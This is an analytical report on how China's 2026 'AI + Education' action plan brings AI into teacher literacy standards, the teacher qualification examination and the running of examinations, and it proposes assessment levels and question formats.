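# AI in examinations and teacher certification under China's "AI + Education" action plan

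## What the plan says about teachers and examinations

The "AI + Education" Action Plan is a Chinese government policy for bringing artificial intelligence into teaching, research and educational administration. The Ministry of Education issued it in April 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Data Administration. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). The plan's sixteen numbered items range from AI lessons for primary pupils to forecasts of population change.

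Two of these items bear directly on examinations. Item 5 makes AI a subject on which the state examines people who want to teach, while item 8 makes AI a tool for running examinations, from writing the questions to marking the answers. News reports have blurred this difference. The state news agency Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026), published the same day as the plan, refers to "incorporating AI into teacher qualification exams and certification processes", which could mean that candidates will answer questions about AI or that AI will mark their answers. The Chinese original from the Ministry of Education (教育部, 2026) leaves little doubt that AI goes into the content (内容) of the examination and of certification. Xinhua's report omits the word "content", but China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026), published five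 days later, conveys the meaning with the phrase "AI knowledge".

Either change can go ahead without the other. The ministry could add questions about AI to a paper that people write and mark by hand, or use software to mark a paper with nothing about AI in it. The two changes also raise different problems, which testing specialists' terms "validity" and "reliability" help to distinguish. Validity is how far a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Reliability is how far a person's score would stay the same if the test or the marker changed. A multiple-choice question about AI may produce very reliable marks but have poor validity, because a candidate can memorise the answer without becoming a better teacher.

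### Item 5: AI as something teachers must know

Item 5 begins with an order to write a teacher AI literacy standard, a national statement of what teachers should know and be able to do with AI. AI literacy here means the knowledge, skills, judgement and values that a person needs to use AI well. China Daily describes training and assessment as following from the standard. Item 5 does not specify that sequence, though it is sensible because trainers and examiners need something to work from.

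Training is meant to differ by level and type of post (分层分类), so a headteacher and a kindergarten teacher need not take the same course. It is also meant to reach everyone, but the ministries do not define this "full coverage", and the item sets no number of hours, deadline or final test. China had 18.70 million full-time teachers in 2025, including 2.61 million in pre-school education and 10.70 million in the nine years of compulsory schooling, according to the national education statistics bulletin, *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026).

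The ministries call for a system that assesses serving teachers through realistic situations (情境化), with tools that use AI and are graded by difficulty. This is the only part of item 5 in which AI is both a tool for testing and the subject of the test. The ministries encourage local authorities and schools to assess teachers on a large scale and use the results to decide what help each teacher needs. The clause does not link a poor result to pay, promotion or the loss of a licence.

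For future teachers, the plan calls on the universities that train them to bring AI and other new technologies into the curriculum. The licensing clause adds AI, in one short phrase, to the content of the teacher qualification examination and of certification. It does not specify a paper, a list of topics or a type of question. It also leaves "certification" (认证) undefined, and local authorities use a slightly different word, 认定, for the official act of granting a teaching qualification. The plan's wording could therefore mean either a step in licensing or a separate credential. *从持证上岗到善用智能 筑牢高素质专业化教师队伍根基* (果 and 金, 2026), a November report for state radio, referred to the "training and certification" of teachers' AI literacy, which sounds more like a separate credential.

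The item ends with an incentive by providing that national and provincial teaching achievement awards are to include projects in intelligent education. The rules for the 2026 national round in basic education, *2026年基础教育国家教学成果奖评审工作安排*, require at least two years of testing in schools for a second-class award, four for a first-class award and six for the special award. If later rounds keep those thresholds, work that schools began after the plan came out could not win any award before 2028, or the special award before 2032.

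### Item 8: AI as a tool for running examinations

Item 8 is about the governance of education. Most of it covers matters such as forecasting demand for graduates, matching students to jobs and detecting safety risks on campus. In its one sentence on examinations, the ministries undertake to promote the use of AI to write questions (智能命题), assemble them into papers (智能组卷), monitor the examination room (智能监考) and mark the answers (智能评卷).

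CSET's English version translates the first term, 智能命题, as "intelligent essay topic generation", which is too narrow. 命题 can mean setting a topic for a composition, but in an examination it means writing the questions, in any subject and of any type. The rest of the sentence supports this reading, since the four terms run in order from drafting a paper to marking it. Someone who read only the English would miss the use of AI to write exam questions, which is perhaps the application with the widest consequences, because whoever writes the questions decides what candidates have to know.

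The sentence does not specify which examinations it covers, so it could apply to a school's end-of-term tests, the university entrance examination or the teacher qualification examination. Its list of applications is also open-ended, because it ends with 等 ("and so on"). Item 7 covers homework separately and uses a different word for marking (批改).

Some related technology is already in place at the qualification examination. In *上海市2026年下半年全国中小学教师资格考试（笔试）考前公告发布* (2026), the Shanghai government's news service, 上海发布, told candidates for the September 2026 written test to expect face recognition and "smart" security gates at the entrance. These systems check candidates' identities and what they are carrying. The AI monitoring described in item 8 goes further, with software that analyses video from inside the room for signs of cheating and alerts a person.

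### The risks in item 16

In item 16, the ministries order security standards for AI in education, reviews of what education models generate, rules for devices in schools, and arrangements for registering and monitoring AI systems and responding to emergencies. They intend these measures to prevent forgery and fraud, academic misconduct, exam-driven competition, and leaks of private information.

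The Chinese phrase for exam-driven competition is 应试内卷, which CSET translates as exam-oriented "rat races". According to the translator's note, 内卷 (*neijuan*, or "involution") describes people competing with so many similar rivals that they lose hope of standing out. In item 16, the ministries worry that AI will intensify this competition, presumably through more drilling for tests. This concern is in some tension with item 5, because a new topic in a national licensing examination gives candidates more to cram, and AI tools make cramming easier.

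The privacy risk applies most directly to item 8, because monitoring software relies on video of candidates and entrance checks rely on images of their faces. Item 16 does not specifically address wrong marks, honest candidates whom software flags as cheats, or how to appeal against either. Its list of risks is open-ended, so officials could add these later, but the risks it names now concern misuse and leakage more than error.

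### Legal force and timetable

The plan is a notice (通知), document number 教科信〔2026〕1号, and has administrative authority rather than the force of a statute. The Teachers Law and the State Council's Teacher Qualification Regulations set the rules on who may teach, and a Ministry of Education order sets the rules on cheating in national examinations. The plan does not amend any of these, and it contains no penalties. The ministries present it as a way to carry out two higher-level documents, the 2024–2035 outline for making China an "education powerhouse" and the State Council's opinions on the "AI+" initiative, and lower levels of government have strong reasons to follow it.

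The final part of the plan divides the work among government departments, local authorities and schools. Education departments draw up action plans and coordinate. Development and reform departments support eligible projects, science and technology departments plan research, and the industry and data departments provide policy support and help with data sharing. Local authorities and schools must include "AI + Education" in their development plans and write implementation plans that suit their circumstances. No body has the specific task of changing the teacher qualification examination. In practice, the change would have to come from the central government, because the education ministry's examinations authority organises the test nationally.

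CSET's translation makes the plan look more like legislation than it is. It uses "shall" in almost every sentence, while the Chinese mostly has a bare verb with no subject, as is usual in such policy documents. The strength of each clause depends on the verb. The plan uses direct verbs for the literacy standard ("formulate", 制定) and the licensing examination ("incorporate", 纳入). It only "encourages" (鼓励) large-scale assessment of serving teachers, and it "promotes" (推动) the use of AI in running examinations. Xinhua's statement that the plan "suggests" putting AI into the qualification examination is therefore too weak, but the plan does not set a binding rule with a starting date.

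The plan sets no date for adding AI to the teacher licensing examination. Its only deadline is 2030, by which the "deep integration" of AI and education should have "basically" taken shape, and that goal does not mention teacher licensing. The ministries also do not specify what share of the marks AI should carry. They could add a single question or a whole paper, next year or at the end of the decade, and still comply with the plan.

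Reports also disagree on when the plan appeared. The document is dated 2 April 2026, the ministry's web page has a creation date of 8 April, and publication followed on 10 April. *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, gave 8 April as the date of issue.

### How a person becomes a licensed teacher

Most people who want to teach in a Chinese kindergarten, school or secondary vocational school must pass the national qualification examination, which has a written test and an interview. Inner Mongolia's notice for the September sitting, *内蒙古自治区2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试（笔试）报名公告*, describes passing as the precondition for entering the profession. Candidates must also meet education requirements. In Heilongjiang, according to 孙 (2026), in *中小学教师资格考试笔试报名即将开始*, upper secondary candidates need a bachelor's degree and lower secondary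 candidates need at least a junior-college diploma. Kindergarten and primary candidates also need a junior-college diploma, unless they trained at a teachers' school. Undergraduates can take the examination from their third year.

The written test is on paper. In *@湖南考生：下半年教师资格笔试9月12日举行，7月3日起报名*, 秦 (2026) tells candidates in Hunan that the number of test papers depends on the level of school.

| Time, 12 September 2026 | Kindergarten | Primary | Secondary, including vocational |
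|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–11:00 | Comprehensive quality | Comprehensive quality | Comprehensive quality |
| 13:00–15:00 | Childcare and teaching | Education and teaching | Educational knowledge |
| 16:00–18:00 | No paper | No paper | Subject knowledge and teaching ability |

Each level has its own version of the morning paper. Vocational teachers of specialised trades do not take the late-afternoon paper, and interviewers examine their subject knowledge instead. The ministry sets the pass line. 赵 (2026) reported in *9月12日开考！湖南发布2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试公告* that a pass in one paper lasts two years. Only candidates with valid passes in all their papers can go on to the interview.

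In the interview, a candidate prepares a lesson, teaches part of it to the examiners and answers their questions. Fujian's examinations authority lists what examiners look for in *笔试成绩11月6日发布！2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试最新公告* (福建省教育考试院, 2026): professional ethics, psychological qualities, bearing, speech and thinking, together with skill in designing, delivering and evaluating lessons. AI is not on the list, and the standard and syllabus behind it are still labelled "trial" (试行). Primary candidates can choose information technology as their interview subject, but that option is for people who will teach computing, while Item 5 concerns everyone.

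Candidates who pass both parts receive a certificate that is valid for three years. To obtain a licence, they must then apply to the education authorities for official recognition (认定) and meet further conditions. In Chongqing's 2026 notice, *重庆市2026年中小学教师资格认定公告*, these include good character, the required education, physical and mental health, and a set level of spoken Mandarin, which is higher for teachers of Chinese. Under interim measures the ministry issued in 2013, teachers in post must renew their registration every five years and complete a minimum amount of training in each cycle. Item 5 does not mention registration, so on its face AI would affect how people obtain a licence but not how they keep one, though a broad reading of "certification" could cover registration too.

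Some graduates never sit the national examination. In 2020 the ministry allowed universities in a reform scheme to assess the teaching ability of their own education postgraduates and state-funded trainee teachers, and in 2022 it extended this to trainee teachers more generally. Those who pass their university's assessment can apply for recognition without the national test. In Chongqing, for instance, their certificate of professional competence replaces the examination certificate. These graduates would therefore not face questions about AI in the national papers. Item 5 would affect them only through the reform of university courses and, if the ministry interprets the clause that way, the content of the universities' own assessments.

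The number of people who take the examination is less clear. Neither Shanghai's notice for the September written test nor the state radio report on the December interviews includes a number of candidates, and the figure of 18.70 million teachers covers people already in post.

### April to December 2026

- 10 April: the ministry published the plan and held a news conference on it.
- 16–17 May: candidates took the interviews for the first half of the year, with results due on 12 June, according to Inner Mongolia's notice, *转发内蒙古自治区2026年上半年中小学教师资格考试（面试）报名公告*.
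- 4 September: Wang Lei, head of the ministry's department for teachers, announced an "AI + teacher development" action and a reform of teacher-education courses, as 程 (2026), in *教育部：将实施"人工智能+教师发展"行动*, reported.
- 12 September: candidates sat the written test for the second half of the year.
- 10 October: the ministry launched full-coverage AI literacy training for teachers, according to 周 and 郝 (2026), in *教育部：教师发展中心全新上线 教师AI素养全覆盖培训启动*.
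- 6 November: results of the written test came out and registration for the interviews opened.
- November: an AI literacy framework for pupils appeared.
- 5–6 December: the interviews for the second half of the year, which Fujian's authority confirmed in 福建省教育考试院's *注意！本周末开考！今天可打印准考证* (2026). Results are due on 8 January 2027.

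## Defining the AI literacy a teacher should have

As of 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Education had not published the teacher AI literacy standard that item 5 orders. When Wang Lei announced the teacher training in September, the ministry plans that 程 reported did not include a standard. State radio's account of the launch in October, *全国教师人工智能素养全覆盖培训启动* (周 and 李, 2026), does not mention one either. In their November review of policy on teachers and AI, 果 and 金 listed a guide, the action plan and the training, but no standard. Officials may have an unpublished draft.

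The ministry has therefore started training teachers before defining what they should learn. In the meantime, trainers and schools have to work from several other documents, issued by different bodies and covering different groups of teachers.

### Documents that fill the gap

The closest thing to a national standard for teachers' AI literacy is *教师数字素养* (Teacher Digital Literacy), which the ministry issued in 2022 as JY/T 0646—2022. It covers digital technology in general under five headings: awareness, knowledge and skills, application, social responsibility, and professional development. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the spread of chatbots that can write a pupil's essay, but its outline is still in use. An association for research in Chinese medicine adapted the five headings in a draft standard for teachers of Chinese medicine, *中医药教师人工智能素养* (中国中医药研究促进会,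 2026), largely by replacing "digital" with "AI".

The most useful document for everyday school work is *教师生成式人工智能应用指引（第一版）* (2025), a guide to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material on request. The ministry's expert committee on the teaching workforce issued it in November 2025. It lists thirty uses in six areas: pupils' learning, teaching, moral and personal development, assessment, administration and research. It then sets out six rules, with eighteen examples of conduct.

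Under these rules, teachers may not use AI output without reviewing it, and they may not leave moral guidance or emotional support to a machine. They may not use an AI system's evaluation of a composition, an artwork or an open-ended assignment as the pupil's final assessment. They must remove names and family details before analysing pupils' results with AI. In principle, primary pupils may not use generative AI on their own.

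Other parts of the guide leave more to the teacher's judgement. For instance, the committee suggests using AI to flag pupils whose grades, attendance or activities look abnormal, but gives little advice on handling false alarms. The guide also sets no levels of proficiency, so while a headteacher can use it to recognise misconduct, it is little help in telling a competent beginner from an expert.

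Vocational colleges have separate guidelines, *职业院校人工智能应用指引（2026版）*, from a ministry steering committee on the use of information technology in vocational teaching. The committee has committed to writing a standard for teachers and outlines six dimensions: human-centred ideas, social responsibility, knowledge and skills, use in teaching, vocational ability, and professional development. It also outlines three tiers, in which teachers first use AI teaching tools with ease, then teach with the AI methods common in their industry, and finally take part in companies' AI projects. These tiers describe different kinds of work more than different degrees of skill, so an excellent hairdressing teacher might never have a reason to reach the third.

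A framework for the AI abilities of university staff and students came out on 19 September 2026 at a forum in Zhuhai. It has separate versions for staff and students, each covering four dimensions (knowledge, tools, practice and ethics) at three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced). According to 方 (2026), in *高校师生AI能力有了"标尺"*, the Anhui Institute of Information Technology led the work after agreeing on a joint project with Anhui Normal University and the AI company iFlytek. The framework is not a ministry document, and universities do not have to adopt it. iFlytek sells AI products for education, so what the framework includes under "tools" deserves a careful look.

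Provinces have been writing their own frameworks too. Guangdong has one for teachers and another for pupils, according to China Education Daily's *培养适应智能时代发展的中小学生* (中国教育报, 2026). Zhejiang issued two trial frameworks in August 2025, one for universities and one for schools, the *浙江省中小学教师人工智能素养框架（试行）* (浙江省教育厅, 2025). The schools framework covers basic literacy, ethics and application. It divides application into 31 situations, such as choosing lesson content or talking to parents, and includes ethical rules alongside them. This makes the framework concrete, but like the national guide it has no levels.

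### Comparison with UNESCO and the European Union

UNESCO published its *AI competency framework for teachers* in 2024. It has five dimensions: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and AI for professional development. Each dimension has three levels, "acquire", "deepen" and "create", which gives fifteen competencies. The vocational committee's outline is very similar but adds vocational ability as a sixth dimension. Zhejiang's education department cites UNESCO's framework as a model but organises its own by teachers' tasks.

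| Document | Issuing body | Main divisions | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher Digital Literacy, 2022 | Ministry of Education | 5 dimensions | None |
| Generative AI guide, 2025 | Ministry's expert committee on teachers | 6 areas of use, 6 rules | None |
| Zhejiang schools framework, 2025 | Provincial education department | 3 parts, 31 situations | None |
| Vocational guidelines, 2026 | Ministry's vocational steering committee | 6 dimensions (standard not yet written) | 3 |
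| University framework, 2026 | Anhui Institute of Information Technology | 4 dimensions | 3 |
| UNESCO framework, 2024 | UNESCO | 5 dimensions | 3 |

The frameworks with levels in the table suit the planning of courses and assessments, while the documents organised by task or rule are easier for teachers to apply in their daily work. The national standard has to serve both purposes, because the action plan calls for training by level and post, and for assessments graded by difficulty.

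The European Union has taken a looser approach. All national delegations had approved Consejo de la Unión Europea's *Proyecto de Conclusiones del Consejo sobre el profesorado* (2026) by April 2026, and it went to education ministers for adoption on 11 May. The text describes AI literacy as knowledge, skills and competences relating to AI, together with critical thinking and media literacy, but it contains no levels and no test. It invites member states to include AI literacy in initial training, induction and later professional development "where appropriate". It also asks the European Commission to update DigCompEdu, the EU's framework for teachers' digital competence.

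The European and Chinese texts largely agree on classroom practice. Both expect teachers to evaluate AI output critically, protect pupils' data and not hand the human side of teaching over to AI. They differ more on what teachers are owed. The Council of the European Union wants teachers' autonomy protected, asks governments to consider AI's effect on workload, and wants teachers to help design and evaluate AI initiatives. The Chinese guide promises lighter work and asks schools to provide the necessary conditions, but most of its detail concerns teachers' duties. A standard that only lists duties could hold teachers responsible for things their school controls, such as whether they have a safe tool to use.

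*How Should AI Shape Teacher Education?* (Sparks, 2026) describes an American framework from August 2026 as a set of next steps for teacher-preparation programmes to consider, at a time when school districts still provide most of the training. China's plan puts more of the burden on individuals, because each candidate must pass the licensing examination.

### What the pupils' framework asks of teachers

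The ministry has already decided what pupils should learn about AI. Its general office signed the AI literacy framework for primary and secondary pupils on 17 November 2026, and the ministry published it on 30 November with a notice to provincial education departments (*教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, 2026). An official told Global Times that schools had been working with unclear goals and little guidance (*China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework*, 2026).

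The framework's central idea is that people should stay in charge when they work with AI. It has four dimensions and twelve indicators, which 唐 and 刘 (2026), in *如何培养学生做AI的主人*, list in full:

| Dimension | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Values | Putting people first; sustainable development |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI; AI and the development of society |
| Skills | Defining and breaking down a problem; interacting with and guiding AI; screening and evaluating content; reflecting and improving |
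| Thinking | Computational; systems; critical; innovative |

The ministry gives a separate description of each indicator for primary, lower secondary and upper secondary pupils, 36 in total. Primary pupils mainly experience AI and form first ideas about it. Lower secondary pupils learn to understand and apply it, and upper secondary pupils use it for complex tasks and examine its effects from several points of view.

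These expectations apply to many teachers outside computing, because the ministry encourages schools to combine AI with ordinary subjects. Teachers must be able to explain how AI works and where it fails, at a level their pupils can understand. In 焦 (2026), *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问*, the head of the ministry's basic education department says pupils should also consider privacy, intellectual property, unequal access and environmental impact. Few teachers studied any of this in connection with AI when they trained.

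Primary pupils are supposed to experience AI at first hand, but under the 2025 guide they should not use generative AI alone. An adult can satisfy both requirements by directing the activity. A primary teacher therefore needs to know how to run a supervised demonstration with thirty or forty children, which is a different skill from using a chatbot to prepare a lesson.

Teachers also have to judge pupils' AI literacy. The ministry encourages performance-based assessment because a written test cannot directly measure values or the quality of someone's thinking. In this kind of assessment, pupils carry out a realistic task, such as analysing a case or solving a problem with AI, and the teacher considers both the process and the result. However, it can be hard to tell which ideas came from the pupil.

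Many teachers already face this problem with homework. 唐 and 刘 describe well-organised, elegantly phrased holiday compositions from pupils whose writing is much weaker in closed-book examinations. They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces, in which over 60 per cent had used AI. Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told them that schools should ask how far a pupil may use AI, who makes the judgements, and what record of the process remains. To follow this advice, a teacher has to collect drafts, read pupils' exchanges with the AI system and ask pupils about their choices. This takes far longer than marking a finished essay, and the framework provides no extra time for it.

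The head of basic education warned schools against reducing the framework to a checklist of skills or turning its requirements into new examination targets. The warning is sensible, but it comes from an interview and is not in the notice's four sets of instructions. Those instructions do require local authorities to include pupils' AI literacy in assessments of educational quality and in pupils' all-round evaluations. Xinhua headlined its report on the first of these requirements, *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). Judging schools on AI literacy gives them a reason to drill pupils in it, despite the official's warning.

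### Choices in writing the standard

**One standard or several.** A single standard would give every province and university the same reference point. It would also be fairer to teachers who move between provinces or change the level they teach. But a standard written for everyone tends to be too demanding for some. Zhejiang's schools framework covers staff from kindergartens to secondary vocational schools. Its expectations for educational research include mastering the "dynamic optimisation of model parameters", which a kindergarten teacher seems unlikely to need.

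Separate standards can be much more specific. The Chinese medicine draft includes AI-assisted diagnostic instruments and the analysis of classical case records, which matter almost only to teachers of Chinese medicine. But if every specialism writes its own standard, the standards will overlap and conflict, and someone will have to keep each one up to date. A short common core with supplements for particular teaching posts seems better. The core could cover checking AI output, protecting data, supervising pupils' use of AI and knowing which decisions a person must make.

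**Knowledge of how AI works or skill in using it.** Teachers need some technical knowledge to explain the principles in the pupils' framework. It also helps them anticipate AI's mistakes. A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a convincing reference to a book that does not exist. A teacher who understands this knows to check the references even when the writing looks careful.

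However, most teachers will use AI without ever building it, and they have limited time for training. A teacher can define a neural network correctly and still give students a bad worksheet. Zhejiang counts running a large model on local equipment among school teachers' basic abilities, and the vocational committee expects its teachers to be able to train and adjust models. These skills may suit a teacher of computing or industrial automation, but neither document cites evidence that they improve teaching in other subjects. A reasonable test for including technical knowledge in the common core is whether it would change what a teacher does in class.

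A standard that names specific tools is easier to teach and check than one that sets out lasting principles. "Can use the lesson-planning assistant on the national platform" is clear to a trainer, while "uses AI appropriately" could mean almost anything. But naming products ties the standard to what is popular when it is written and gives their makers an advantage. The Chinese medicine draft names Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, Tencent's Hunyuan and OpenAI's GPT series as examples of large models. The names appear only in a definition, so they have little effect, but two software companies helped draft the text. It would be safer to name products only in training materials, which the ministry can replace without reopening the standard.

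Recent documents seem intended to be revised soon. The committee labelled the 2025 guide a "first edition". The pupils' framework is the "2026 edition", and the ministry has promised to keep updating it. The vocational committee revised guidelines it had issued in May 2025. The 2022 digital literacy standard has already fallen behind.

Frequent revision also causes problems. Universities need time to change courses, and a student who begins a four-year degree under one version could face a licensing examination based on another. Candidates who pass their written papers at different sittings could combine results based on different versions. Year groups also become harder to compare, because a change in average scores may reflect the new standard more than any change in the teachers. The ministry could keep the core fixed for perhaps four or five years and review the examples and supplements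 every year. It would also need a way to make urgent corrections, for instance if a new kind of tool created a serious privacy risk.

### One requirement at three levels

The wording of individual statements also affects how reliably teachers can be assessed against them. Several existing frameworks describe states of mind, which an observer cannot see, or use adverbs such as "skilfully", which two observers may interpret differently. The Chinese medicine draft, for example, expects teachers to have the determination to overcome difficulties with AI.

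"Checks AI output before using it in class" is better but still too vague, because a teacher who glances at a worksheet and one who works through every answer could both claim to have checked it. An observable statement needs to specify the material, what the teacher does with it, and what evidence remains.

The definition should cover the duties in the 2025 guide. Teachers must check the facts, review the material for bias and improper values, and judge whether it suits their pupils. They must also send sensitive material about ethnicity, religion or ideology to the school for review. Because these duties apply to every teacher, the lowest level has to include all of them, so beginners should be responsible for checking bias as well as facts. The levels can differ in how difficult the material is and how much help the teacher has.

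| Level | Material | What the teacher does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | An AI-drafted worksheet in the teacher's own subject, with a textbook and checklist to hand | Works through every question; compares factual claims with a reliable source; corrects or removes anything wrong, biased or unsuitable; refers sensitive material to the school | A marked-up worksheet with a reason or source beside each change |
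| Intermediate | An AI analysis of a class's test results, with no checklist | Decides what needs checking; compares the analysis with a sample of pupils' original answers; identifies any conclusion that the answers do not support | The sample, the teacher's notes and a revised lesson plan |
| Advanced | Materials that several colleagues have made with AI | Writes a checking procedure; tries it on material with known errors; revises it to catch the errors it missed; reports recurring faults to the supplier | The procedure, the results of the trial and the revised version |

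The intermediate task reflects something teachers already do. A teacher in Tianjin told 周 and 李 that he enters anonymised data into an AI agent and immediately gets a display of the topics his class has not mastered. Such a display looks authoritative, and a teacher could easily reorganise a week's lessons around a mistake in it.

At the basic level, an assessor could prepare a physics worksheet on boiling for lower secondary pupils. It might state that water boils at 100°C everywhere, which is wrong in Lhasa, where the air pressure is much lower. It might also include a calculation the class has not learned and pictures in which every scientist is a man. The assessor should add a surprising but true statement, such as that water can boil at room temperature if the pressure is low enough, to identify teachers who delete it out of caution without checking it.

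A weakness of this task is that a good physics teacher might spot the false statement without knowing anything about AI. The score would then partly measure knowledge of physics, which the qualification examination already tests for secondary teachers. Adding an invented textbook reference to the task would help, since finding it depends less on physics and more on knowing what AI systems tend to get wrong. Some overlap is unavoidable because teachers cannot check material in a subject they do not understand.

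Time also matters, because most candidates would probably find the errors in a worksheet if they had an hour, but a working teacher may have ten minutes. If checking the worksheet takes longer than writing it from scratch, it makes sense not to use AI for it. A teacher who reaches that conclusion should still be able to meet the standard.

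## Adding AI to the teacher qualification examination and certification

When the ministry presented the plan in April, CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, opened its report with the change to the qualification examination. Eight months later, no revised syllabus, sample question or official timetable was publicly known. Candidates in the second half of the year appear to have taken the same examination as before.

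Inner Mongolia's notice for the written test on 12 September referred candidates to the standards and syllabus on the national examination website and mentioned no new content. That month, 程 reported Wang Lei's plans for teachers, which covered training and university courses but gave no date for adding AI to the examination. In November, 果 and 金 repeated the action plan's clause on the examination, also without a date. State radio's guide to the interviews of 5 and 6 December, published two days before they began, does not include AI in its list of qualities and skills.

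Some candidates may still have been asked about AI. The September papers do not seem to be public, and a computer picks the interview questions at random from a bank. An essay topic or interview question could easily have touched on chatbots. But AI was not a stated requirement, so candidates had no particular reason to prepare for it.

A larger reform may be some years away. In June 2026 the national office for education research invited proposals on eleven examination topics. One is how to assess people entering school teaching, including how to reform the content and form of the qualification examination. Its description is about keeping up with changes in the school curriculum and does not mention AI. The chosen project will receive 100,000 yuan, the smallest of the three grants. It will last two or three years with no extension, so results are unlikely before the middle of 2028. The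 ministry could add a few AI questions without waiting for this research, but a full redesign is unlikely before the project ends.

### The present papers and interview

The morning paper, Comprehensive Quality (综合素质), covers the values and general abilities a teacher should have. Its syllabus has five modules, and AI could fit into any of them.

| Module | Share of paper | AI content that could fit |
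|---|---|---|
| Professional outlook | 13% | Which decisions a teacher should not leave to AI |
| Education law | 13% | Protecting pupils' data |
| Professional ethics | 13% | Using an AI evaluation as a pupil's final assessment |
| Cultural literacy | 13% | How a language model produces text |
| Basic abilities | 48% | Checking and using AI output |

The basic abilities module already covers some information technology. Candidates should be able to search the internet, sort and store what they find, analyse data from tests, and make digital teaching materials. This wording would probably allow a question about checking a chatbot's answer, although candidates wouldn't expect one from reading the syllabus.

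According to 233网校's *2019下半年教师资格笔试科目一之综合素质（小学）* (2019), a test-preparation guide, the primary-school version of the paper carries 150 marks. It has 29 multiple-choice questions worth two marks each, three case questions worth 14 each and an essay worth 50. If that structure still holds, four multiple-choice questions on AI would carry about 5 per cent of the marks, and a single case question about 9 per cent.

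In the secondary version of the early-afternoon paper, multiple-choice questions are worth about 30 per cent of the marks and written answers the rest. The subject papers can include a full lesson-planning task. In upper secondary English, for example, lesson design is worth 27 per cent, and the sample task is to plan a 45-minute reading lesson for a class of 40.

According to Ningxia's 2025 guidance, the questions and the pass line are the same nationwide. Candidates must pass each paper separately, but within a paper a strong answer on one topic can make up for a weak answer on another.

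The interview is similar in this respect. The 2012 version of the trial syllabus divides 100 marks among eight areas. Delivering the lesson is worth 35 marks, including eight for work on the blackboard. Speech and thinking are worth 15 each, designing the lesson and evaluating it 10 each, and professional understanding, psychological qualities and bearing five each.

### Where AI could go

Comprehensive Quality is the easiest paper to start with because every candidate takes it. Inner Mongolia lists only five versions of it: one for kindergarten and two each for primary and secondary, where music, physical education and art candidates take a separate version. The early-afternoon paper also has five versions and would allow more questions about classroom practice.

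The subject papers would allow the most realistic questions, since a chemistry teacher and a history teacher need to watch for different mistakes. But there are 29 of them, 15 for lower secondary and 14 for upper secondary. Putting AI questions only in these papers would also miss all kindergarten and primary candidates and some vocational ones.

A separate AI paper would make clear what the ministry wanted, but it would also be the most expensive choice. In Inner Mongolia, candidates pay 70 yuan for each paper they enter. Kindergarten and primary candidates could take the AI paper in the late afternoon, but secondary candidates already have a full day of exams and would probably have to return on another day.

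It seems best to start with one case question on AI in Comprehensive Quality and a few multiple-choice questions on rules that every teacher must know. AI could be added to the interview once examiners have had some training. This approach would reach candidates for every level of school without adding an exam paper, though it would leave subject-specific uses of AI largely untested.

### The same skill in three formats

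Lesson planning is a useful skill for comparing question formats because many teachers already use AI for it. In the annex to the 2025 guide, a teacher uploads the topic, textbook content, information about the class and preferred methods, and an AI system drafts or improves the plan. The teacher then has to decide whether the plan is good.

Suppose an AI system has drafted a plan for a 40-minute primary school lesson on a Tang dynasty poem. The plan has each pupil question a chatbot alone. It quotes a commentary from a book that does not exist, and its activities add up to 50 minutes.

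A multiple-choice question could ask what the teacher should do about the chatbot activity. The options might be to keep it, have pupils use their parents' accounts, ask the AI system whether the activity is safe, or replace it with a teacher-led demonstration. The last answer is correct under the 2025 guide. The question takes about a minute to answer, and a machine can mark it. However, a correct answer shows only that the candidate knows the rule or can recognise the most cautious option. The question also reveals where the fault is, which is often the hardest thing to find in practice.

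In a written case, the candidate would receive the whole plan, the poem and a short description of the class. The task could be to identify three faults, explain how to check or correct each one, and rewrite one activity. Of the 14 marks, six could go to the faults, three to the checks or corrections and five to the rewritten activity. Candidates would have about 15 minutes if they followed 233网校's advice to spend 45 minutes on the three cases.

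This is much closer to a teacher's work. But a case takes up as many marks as seven multiple-choice questions, which could cover seven different topics. A candidate who happens to know the poem well has an advantage, and two markers may disagree about whether the new activity is good.

An interview task could use the same printed plan. *江西省2026年下半年中小学教师资格考试（面试）12月5日至12月6日举行* (江西省教育厅, 2026) gives candidates 20 minutes to prepare, then up to five minutes to answer two set questions, up to ten to teach and up to five to answer questions about the lesson. An examiner could ask what the candidate had changed in the AI plan and why, then follow up if the answer was vague. These questions would have to come after the lesson, because Jiangxi gives no marks to candidates who describe a lesson instead of teaching it.

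| Format | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Knowledge of rules and common faults | Candidates can guess or memorise answers |
| Written case | Finding faults and explaining corrections | One case covers little ground, and markers may disagree |
| Interview | Adapting a plan, teaching it and defending the choices | It takes examiners' time, and scores depend on who they are |

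None of these tasks tests whether someone can use an AI system. The written test is on paper, and Jiangxi's education department bans phones, smart watches, smart glasses and similar devices, even when switched off, from every room used for the interview, including the preparation room. A candidate can say how to check the commentary but cannot look for the book.

A live task would need a computer for each candidate and the same version of the same AI tool. Even then, two candidates who type the same request may, by chance, receive drafts of different quality. Shandong already runs its examination for university teachers on computers, but it needed only five test centres over two days in April. The June research call includes a project on the technology and security of large-scale computer-based examinations, which suggests that the national examination is not ready for a live task. For now,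 a printed AI draft is fairer and tests the more important skill of judging the output.

### Writing the questions and giving notice

The ministry's examinations authority should have teachers from each level of school and AI specialists write the AI questions together. An AI specialist may not know what is practical with a class of 40 six-year-olds, and a good primary teacher may write a question based on a misunderstanding of how chatbots work. Before using a question, the authority could ask other specialists to answer it without seeing the answer key. If they choose different answers, the question needs revision before it is used.

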